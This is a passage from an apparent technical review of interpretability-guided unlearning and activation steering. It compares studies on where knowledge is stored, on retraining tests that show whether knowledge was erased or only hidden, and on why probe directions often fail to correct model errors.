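A model that forgets more of the target knowledge usually retains less of its other knowledge, so comparing methods at one arbitrary point in training can favor either one. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted retention against forgetting throughout training and measured the area under the curve. They also measured how well the model had forgotten when its general performance had fallen to 95% of the original level. Random vectors did best on both measures in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. Their areas under the curve were 0.529 in Llama and 0.582 in OLMo2, compared with 0.525 and 0.542 for the best localization method in each model.

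This could mean that the methods locate facts badly, or that locating them doesn't help. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights on the retain set alone. The resulting model has never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They tried to unlearn the forget set in two ways from the same starting point, changing either only the planted vectors (the oracle location) or only a different random 10%.

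They did this with four unlearning methods: WGA, a form of gradient ascent on the forget set; NPO and DPO, which treat the forget answers as bad examples; and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget questions. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo2, random | OLMo2, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
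| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both measures, the oracle location did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no p-value was below 0.31. Five runs are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the averages in the table never differ by more than 0.007. In the earlier test of localization methods, the choice of vectors changed the same measure by up to 0.074. The measure can therefore detect a bad choice of region, and it shows that the random regions were not bad choices.

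This is surprising because undoing the training from step 2 within the planted region would restore the ideal model exactly, and no change to the random region can do that. The unlearning methods may not find this solution because their objectives depend only on the model's outputs, or in RMU's case on its internal representations, and many different weight changes can satisfy those objectives. Lee and colleagues tested this by training each region to reproduce the ideal model's MLP outputs, layer by layer. The random region could match them about as well as the planted one. This method is impractical because it requires the very model that unlearning is supposed to approximate, but it shows how flexibly the MLP outputs can be adjusted by changing only 10% of the value vectors.

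The experiment covers only MLP blocks, and only facts that the model learned last. Facts from ordinary pretraining may be stored differently. Lee and colleagues also measured only forgetting and retention, not whether the forgotten answers could come back.

### Retraining as a test of removal

As mentioned earlier, brief retraining can reveal knowledge that a correction has only blocked. Let $R(t)$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on forget questions after $t$ steps of retraining, and $R_0(t)$ the accuracy of a model that never knew the answers, after the same retraining. The knowledge that survived unlearning shows up as

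$$R(t) - R_0(t).$$

Without the comparison model, new learning and lucky guesses would count as recovery. For example, if the forget set covers which of three sports each athlete plays, and accuracy rises to 40% after retraining, most of the correct answers could be guesses.

A good test also retrains the model on data other than the answers being tested, since any model can learn those answers if it is trained on them again. One option is to retrain on half of the forget set and test on the other half. Another is to retrain on similar information that was never in the forget set, which may restore the model's ability to retrieve such facts without supplying the answers.

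Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined a retraining test with planted knowledge. They created 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the OLMo models that store personal details of 1,200 fictional people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the weights. The masks consist of single weights scattered through the attention and MLP blocks, except in the last two layers. During further pretraining, training on text about a group could change only the weights in its mask, while training on ordinary text could change all weights. With masks of 1% or 2%, the models didn't reliably memorize the details.

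Three of the groups form the forget set, so its information is in 15% of the available weights. To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets those weights, Boglioni and colleagues compute the probability that a random weight inside the forget masks has changed more than a random weight outside them. A score of 0.5 means the method targets the weights no better than chance. They measured change in several ways and used each method's best score.

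They tested three existing methods and an oracle. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits a few MLP layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO trains the whole model. The oracle, OracleGrad, applies gradient difference only to the weights in the forget masks. The table gives the results for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second. The second column is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model still predicts correctly. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

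| Method | Forget answers still predicted | Change in MMLU (points) | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2%, 37.1% | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8%, 1.6% | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7%, 9.8% | −1.8, −28.8 | 0.515, 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6%, 1.6% | −1.2, −1.5 | 0.915, 0.911 |

SimNPO forgets well while changing the planted weights only slightly more than others. But in the larger model it lost 28.8 points on MMLU, and at least 25 when removing any other type of personal detail. In the 7B model, MemFlex forgot as much as the oracle and still ranked the right tokens first in the answers it was supposed to keep, but the probability of those answers dropped to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle. The oracle's localization score is high by design, because it can't change anything outside the masks.

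For the retraining test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other people whose details it had memorized. They then asked the model about the 100 people in the forget set, up to 200 times per person, and counted the people whose details it revealed at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can erase information that other methods only hide.

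The evidence for this is mixed. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted retraining as well as the oracle did, despite its localization score of about 0.515. MemFlex, with a score of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. Email addresses are also easier to guess than license numbers because they often contain the person's name, so some leaked addresses may have been guessed rather than memorized.

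Low localization scores are also weaker evidence against the existing methods than they seem. Since the masks are random and scattered, every matrix contains about the same share of forget weights, so a method that selects whole matrices can't do better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues checked that the masks leave hardly any visible trace. A classifier for recognizing masked weights scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. LACUNA is therefore good for estimating the value of a perfect diagnosis, but it contains very little that a realistic diagnostic method could detect. Ordinary knowledge may be stored in a more orderly way.

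### Why the two planted-knowledge results differ

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the true location, but in LACUNA the oracle, which is given that location, did best overall. The two results are compatible if editing a random region can hide knowledge but not erase it.

Suppose that planting a fact adds a vector $d$ to the value vector $v_1$, and that a question about the fact activates $v_1$ with a coefficient of 1 and $v_2$ with a coefficient of 0.5. Subtracting $d$ from $v_1$ removes the fact. Subtracting $2d$ from $v_2$ has the same effect on this question, because

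$$1 \cdot d - 0.5 \cdot 2d = 0.$$

Suppose an unrelated question activates $v_2$ with a coefficient of 0.1 and doesn't activate $v_1$. The change to $v_2$ then shifts the output by $-0.2d$, which may be too little to matter. With thousands of vectors to choose from, training can probably find combinations that cancel the fact with even less damage elsewhere. But $d$ is still present in $v_1$, so if later training undoes half of the change to $v_2$, half of $d$ returns to the output.

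Lee and colleagues' measures would not show whether the random regions in their experiment worked like this, but a retraining test might. Training in the right region might not remove the knowledge either, since it could cancel one planted vector with another.

That is only one possible explanation, because the experiments differ in several other ways. Lee and colleagues planted facts in whole value vectors by fine-tuning at the end of training, while Boglioni and colleagues used single weights across the network and mixed the facts into a long stretch of pretraining. Lee and colleagues also left out unlearning methods that train on the retain set, because a company may no longer have that data. The oracle in LACUNA trains on the retain set.

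Only Lee and colleagues used the same objective at both locations. The LACUNA oracle differs from SimNPO not only in its mask but also in its objective, learning rate and balance between forgetting and retention. In their appendix, Boglioni and colleagues describe comparing gradient difference with gradient ascent on the forget set alone, both inside the mask. They don't report running gradient difference on all weights or on a random mask of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the oracle's advantage comes from knowing the location. Either run, followed by the same retraining test, would be more informative than another comparison with existing methods.

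### The best place to train may not be where the fact is

Retraining can't explain the whole difference, because the choice of weights matters more in LACUNA's models even without retraining. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of choosing value vectors, including random choice, and scored them by forgetting minus collateral damage. On a dataset derived from TOFU, random choice came third with both NPO and SimNPO. On LACUNA's 7B model, it came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO.

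Every value vector in LACUNA contains thousands of weights, about 15% of which belong to the forget masks, so choosing one vector over another hardly changes how many planted weights the training can reach. The better methods must therefore have done well for some reason other than locating the planted weights. Perhaps the vectors they chose were more active on the forget questions or less important for everything else.

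Qian and colleagues also planted facts in either the ordinary weights of Qwen2.5-7B or LoRA matrices added to it. Their storage score, computed without any unlearning results, identified the right location almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). They then tried to unlearn each of 36 facts in both locations, training about 6 million parameters each time. Training the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 facts. Unlearning worked better in the location where the fact was stored in 17 of the 36 cases.

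That 47% mainly reflects how good LoRA was, rather than a lack of connection between storage and unlearning. If half of the facts are stored in each place and unlearning almost always works better in one of them, the storage location will match the better place to unlearn about half the time, whatever the effect of storage. The result leaves open whether storage matters when one compares similar sites, such as two sets of MLP weights. But it shows that the tool can matter so much more than the location that a nearly perfect diagnosis doesn't help in choosing an intervention. Hase and colleagues found something similar when they compared layers for fact editing.

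As an alternative, Qian and colleagues choose weights by predicting what the unlearning step would do to them. If $u_g$ is the part of the step that falls on a group of weights $g$, and $\nabla_g \ell$ is the gradient of some loss for those weights, then a small step of size $\eta$ changes that loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla_g \ell,\ u_g \rangle.$$

They calculate this for the forget set, the retain set, other behavior they want to protect, and neutral text. A group ranks highly if changing it should cause a lot of forgetting and little damage, but groups that would change the neutral text rank lower. This ranking is also a diagnosis, but it diagnoses the likely effects of the correction rather than where the model stores the fact.

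The results are promising but uneven. On LACUNA, the method, combined with a step that re-evaluates the choice of weights late in training, beat three selected competitors for each of two objectives, NPO and SimNPO. On the TOFU data, it beat random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007, and it required extra work that random choice doesn't. With gradient difference on LACUNA, five older methods had higher average scores. The groups of weights it selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about 14% of their combined members. If the best weights to train depend this much on the objective, a map of where facts are stored can't identify them by itself.

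### Layers that look facts up

Nobody knows the true location of facts that a model learned in ordinary pretraining, but one kind of diagnosis has helped remove them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on research that divides factual recall into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer.

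Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favor the extraction stage. Editing that stage may block one way of reading out a fact while leaving the fact in the residual stream. They tested this expectation on 16 facts from CounterFact. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights.

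Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes by training probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer and choosing the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they used patching, first to find the components that act directly on the answer and then to find the MLP layers that have the largest effect through those components.

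They then fine-tuned only the selected components to remove or change facts. For comparison, they trained all weights, all MLP layers, and random selections. The table shows the results of trying to remove the fact that basketball players play basketball. Each number is the share of correct answers.

| Weights trained | Original question | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
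| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching produced a model that never gave the forgotten sport, basketball, in reply to the original question but chose it from a list 76.7% of the time. Training the lookup layers also prevented the direct answer, and the model chose basketball from the list only 11.0% of the time. Training all weights came much closer to this result, at 19.6% on multiple choice and 1.8 points lower on MMLU. The list contained four sports, so a model that had forgotten the answer would pick basketball about 25% of the time. Both rates are below that, which suggests that both models had learned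 to avoid the answer, and the difference between them isn't clear evidence of deeper forgetting.

Training random components is a poor control here because it removed hardly any knowledge, even when tested on the original question. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing, and the full model, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random components.

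Their strongest result comes from another task, in which they edited models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the new answer appeared over 40 percentage points more often than with the other main methods. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. This restored up to 63% of the lost information in models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers.

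But full training, all MLP layers and both kinds of random selection were also "competitive" on the retraining test, so the largest difference was between two kinds of diagnosis. Causal tracing made the edit easier to reverse than random selection did, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' first experiment, where existing localization methods also did worse than random choice. A diagnosis based on the final answer can therefore make removal less effective, because it directs the correction toward the last steps before the output.

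Probe results supported this explanation. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, a probe could still decode the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, it could decode the new sport earlier and more consistently than with any other method. But the probes aren't an entirely independent test, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

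The retraining test also failed on some tasks because it couldn't distinguish between versions of the model. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf and then retrained on half of the players, every version recovered completely, because half of the players are enough to teach the general rule. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, but lookup-layer edits did better on multiple-choice questions.

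### Small budgets and broad capabilities

A diagnosis may help more when only a few weights can be changed. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) tried to remove broad capabilities instead of single facts, using multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards. Das and Roy paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, patched activations in both directions, and scored each module by the sum of its noising and denoising effects.

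Changing just a few of the highest-scoring modules lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions considerably more than changing the same number of random modules. When they changed more modules, the advantage shrank and in several cases nearly disappeared. This could help explain why Lee and colleagues found no advantage with 10% of all value vectors. In the truthfulness experiment, too, location mattered more for single heads than for sets of 16. But the comparison measures only the drop in accuracy, and changing modules that matter for everything would also lower accuracy.

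Das and Roy's full method trains about 1% of the weights in the selected modules and avoids changing them in directions that would harm other abilities. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, where guessing gives 25%, and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent on all weights lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

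The full method also slowed relearning without preventing it. Starting from about 40% accuracy, the model regained the hazardous knowledge more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or with a method that changes representations. Neither comparison applied the full method to random modules, so the slower recovery may come from the protected directions as much as from the location.

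## Steering from information that a probe can read

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from the activations of a model that goes on to give the wrong one. The examples that train the probe also provide a direction for steering the model, so steering looks like the natural remedy. Inference-time intervention made models more truthful this way, but several studies from 2026 tried the same step on other errors and mostly failed. Some of these failures are evidence about steering, while others mainly reflect how the researchers designed the experiment.

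### Emergencies that a triage model misses

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of correcting models that screen patient messages for danger. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 test cases contained a hazard, such as a harmful drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of these (45.1%). A probe on its layer-23 activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

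Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC and describe a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two measures aren't on the same scale. The probe was right in 96% of all 400 cases and the model in 70%, which is still a large gap.

They tried to close it in four ways:

1. **Concept steering.** Steerling-8B, a different model, passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose values a user can overwrite. For each case, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards.
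2. **SAE features.** They trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen, chose the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards, and set them to their average values on the hazards Qwen had detected.
3. **A mean direction at layer 22.** They steered with the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones.
4. **A "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23.** They computed this in the same way, one layer later.

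The third method is steering, although Basu and colleagues call it activation patching. It copies nothing from another run, and it differs from the fourth method mainly in the layer where it is applied.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
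| Mean direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept-steering result is hard to interpret. Of the five fixed values the researchers tried for the hazard concepts, zero worked best, even though switching the concepts off should make a model miss more hazards. Editing random concepts worked about as well. After the random edit, Steerling flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had detected, so its earlier answer hardly predicted the new one. The baseline answers were randomly sampled at temperature 1, so running the model again without an edit might have changed almost as many of them. The concepts also contributed little, since 99.92% of their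 values were below 0.01.

The SAE's null result is weak evidence too. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE, which has about 117 million weights, on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases. An average of 1,455 features were active for each token, which is far from sparse, so setting 20 of them to their average values may barely change the activation. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may have been too small. Running an edit known to work would have helped rule out a mistake in the code.

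The separator vector's net gain rose with steering strength, from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested. A random direction matched it at strength 1 but had a net loss of 6 at strength 5, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing one at strength 10. The separator vector therefore probably has a real effect, although it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which would tend to inflate its measured effect.

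A bigger problem is that all these counts cover only the 144 hazardous cases. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 detections. Basu and colleagues don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms, so we can't tell whether the 19 corrections are repairs.

The scoring program also caused about half of the 79 recorded misses. It searched Qwen's responses for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9% without any steering. Basu and colleagues answer that the same program scored the steered and unsteered responses, but a vector could still raise the measured detection rate by changing Qwen's wording without changing its judgment.

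### Information that is already in the prompt

It is also uncertain how much of the probe's success comes from the model's understanding of the hazards. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of them were hazards. Labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the style of the text, and Basu and colleagues don't report its results separately for the two groups. Its AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, where the model has barely processed the text, so much of the information it uses probably comes directly from the words.

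Information that is easy to read from the prompt may not affect the answer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied when in training such information starts to affect the answer. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training and on four narrow kinds of task. By step 1,000, the earliest stage tested, a probe could read the target almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The largest model's answers were then barely better than chance, at 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

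Xun then steered along the probe's direction. Of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, 43 showed no clear effect, four showed harm, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one showed a benefit. The benefit appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 48 tests. The representations mostly never became causal, although the paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal".

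To explain this, Xun compares how much the activations vary along the probe's direction with the effect of steering along it. The variation grew during training by a factor of up to 57, while the steering effect stayed below 0.11% of that variation. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in the output score by the size of an activation, and it would shrink if the activations grew while the push stayed the same. In the two largest models, steering along a random direction typically had a bigger effect than steering along the probe's direction had anywhere in the study, so the experiment could have missed small effects in those models. Xun's preregistered tests of how the timing depends on model size and training were inconclusive, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as weak under rules set in advance.

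Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in a fully trained model, Gemma 3 4B. Their prompts described gains and losses that were either still on paper or already realized, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A direction built from 756 pairs of prompts also separated the two situations in new prompts, but steering along it did not change the median bet at any strength. The average bet, on a scale up to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered toward "realized" and by 12 francs when they steered the other way.

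The model may represent this distinction without using it to choose a bet, or the direction may capture the distinction poorly. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly which situation a prompt described, steering it toward "realized" along a closely related direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%.

### Errors that develop during the reasoning

Frequent right answers on other attempts are better evidence that a model could have answered a question correctly. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason ten times through each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. If at least six attempts at a question were right, Liu labeled the wrong ones *overthinking*, and these made up 31% of all wrong answers.

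A probe on the activations at the end of a response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% from never predicting overthinking. It detected just 34% of the overthinking cases. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu steered with the average activation for correct answers minus the average for a type of error, and tested this on 1,273 questions. Other versions used the probe's own direction, several layers or several directions at once. None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy. The main one changed it by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three configurations that Liu examined more closely. The same code also successfully steered refusal.

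Liu's explanation is entanglement, meaning the direction associated with the error overlaps with directions the model needs for ordinary reasoning. About 88% of the contrast between correct answers and errors was shared with a general direction from wrong answers to right ones, while for refusal almost nothing was shared. Adding the shared part to every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations fixed 131 answers but broke 177, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference on average.

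The 88% is less striking given that 63% was still shared on average when Liu shuffled the labels among the wrong answers. Any group of wrong answers will differ from the right ones in similar ways. Liu also acknowledges another explanation for the removal experiment, which is that the model may need this direction to reason correctly, rather than the direction being an error signal that happens to overlap with something useful.

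Timing could matter as much as overlap. Before the model started its response, a probe could identify overthinking only 54.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Most of the signal therefore develops while the model writes, and the main probe reads it after the answer is finished. A vector built from finished answers may reflect the consequences of a mistake more than its cause. Liu also tried vectors from just before the response, without success, but the probe had found little signal at that point.

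Steering only where the probe is confident would not have helped, because the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering across questions (correlation −0.002). A version that steered only when the probe detected a likely error brought no significant gain on 300 questions. Liu got a better result with a small trained network that computes a different edit for each activation. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This result needs replication because so many interventions were tried, but it suggests that using one fixed direction for every question is part of the problem.

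The readable signal was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Liu trained another probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the test questions, it had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple measures of uncertainty. When the model withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Asking the model how confident it was gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.635), but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

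A probe can also be used to choose among several attempts at the same question. With three attempts, taking the answer the probe rated highest gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote. With ten attempts, the majority vote did better, with 72.7% compared with 70.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both methods beat every steering configuration, but they require running the model several times.

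### Where the changed decisions go

Changing a wrong answer always corrects it in a yes-or-no task such as triage, but when there are more options, the new answer can also be wrong. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied models that have to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. Their procedure, SAKIKO, starts by finding a model's most common mix-ups, such as calling a tool when it should decline. A probe then checks each input for signs of a known mix-up. If it finds them, the model processes the input again with a steering direction for that mix-up added at an earlier layer.

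On 548 test questions, this steering corrected 107 wrong decisions by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and made 52 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 55 raised accuracy from 48% to 58%, while steering along a random direction gained only 14. But the probe had fired on only 93 decisions that were already correct, so steering made more than half of those wrong. Another 46 errors changed into different errors, which didn't affect accuracy.

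The same change in a model's action can be right or wrong depending on the request. Suppose steering makes the model ask for more information instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to name a departure city, steering has corrected an error. If the available tools can't handle the request, the model should have declined, so steering has replaced one error with another. If the user had already given all the details, steering has changed a correct decision into an error.

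Even when Li and Li steered only where the probe was at least 90% confident, steering still turned over half of the correct decisions it was applied to into wrong ones. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to where to steer, because it stayed nearly constant across a range of layers whose steering directions varied from useful to no better than noise. In Mistral-7B, steering along the diagnosed direction gained 12 correct decisions, while random directions gained 29 on average.

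On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler correction that adjusts the final scores of the possible actions. Steering changed 38 errors to the right action and 14 to another wrong one, compared with 37 and 21 for adjusting the scores. The difference between 14 and 21 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer an edit inside the model.

For the last three models they tested, Li and Li accepted a change as a repair only if it met ten conditions, which they had fixed in advance. In substance, the conditions require that:

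- the test includes at least 30 errors of the relevant kind, an edit of zero strength reproduces the original results, and the run has no technical failures;
- at most two of 59 random directions of the same size do as well as the diagnosed one;
- more than half of the errors that change reach the right action, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude a result no better than an even split;
- no more than 5% of the originally correct decisions break, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

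| Model | Errors moved to the right action | Errors moved to another wrong action | Correct decisions touched | Of these, broken | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 107 | 46 | 93 | 52 | tested before the conditions existed |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 50 | 1 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 10 | 11 | 1 | no |

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out an even split between right and wrong destinations. Their average results met every threshold, so they might have passed larger tests.

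The successful case gives little evidence about how safe the edit is when it touches a correct decision. The 5% limit applies to all 211 decisions that Qwen3-8B originally got right, but the probe fired on only six of them. If steering breaks a share $q$ of the correct decisions it touches, the chance of seeing no break in $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. With $n = 6$, this falls to 5% only at $q = 0.39$, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. To rule out a rate above 5%, the edit would have to touch at least 59 correct decisions without breaking any. Li and Li report this limitation and leave the stricter condition for future tests.

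### Directions that detect and directions that steer

These studies each concern one kind of error. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of many methods, covering 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 models. In the detection test, a method had to recognize text that contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering test, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

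| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. The last two rows give the most direct test of whether better detection improves steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. A single direction can still do both jobs reasonably well. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction for detection and steering together. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and scored more than five times as high on steering.

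A small example shows why a good detector can be a poor direction to push in. Suppose an activation has two parts,

$$h = (s + n,\ n),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $n$ is noise that affects both parts equally. Subtracting the second part from the first gives exactly $s$, so the ideal probe direction is (1, −1). But the concept itself changes only the first part, so the way to add it is to push along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction also lowers the second part, which the concept never does, and this may disturb whatever later layers use that part for. The difference between the averages with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering, although it is a worse detector when the noise is large.

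In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) recognize this difference in their own method. An SAE has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations, and they treat the second as the feature's true direction. They think Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs because the published labels of the features were poor. They instead match features to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature gets the tag "baseball" if it is active in many posts with that tag and in few others.

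With these labels, SAE steering on several of the sites came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6, but was still clearly worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the improvement came from easier concepts. But easier concepts alone don't explain why SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting when Jørgensen and Hansen scored only whether the concept appeared in the answer.

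The comparison with AxBench is also loose because Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers, kept only the 50 best matches from each site, and chose each feature's steering strength using 20 responses at each candidate strength. They say Wu and colleagues used one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

Their result is still some of the better evidence that a diagnosis can help with steering. They chose features mainly by what activates them, and many of those features also had the expected effect on the output. They also filtered for features that affect the output, but removing that filter made only a modest difference.

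That is somewhat at odds with an earlier study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have a recognizable effect on its output, and found that few features are strong in both respects. Discarding features with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective. Jørgensen and Hansen took the filter they tested from this study. The results may be compatible if carefully matching features to common topics such as baseball already selects those that are strong in both respects.

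The distinction may also explain a result in Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They compared SAEs and probes with the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into scores for output words, as if it came from the last layer. To edit activations with it, they raised a word's score and converted the scores back into an activation. On ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and snow, this generally steered better than SAEs or probes. The logit lens's features correspond to output words, so the method doesn't depend on finding a feature that detects a concept and can also steer the output towards it. But the edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better.

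## Causally tested directions and features used as corrections

In many of those steering trials, a probe could read the information, but it was unclear whether the model used it. Agarwal and colleagues also ablated the layers they had diagnosed to check whether the model depended on them. They studied errors in which a single plus or minus sign is wrong in the middle of a long calculation. For example, when Qwen-2.5-72B computed one 4 × 4 determinant, it got every product and sum right but wrote one minus where the method requires a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

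### The layers that write the sign

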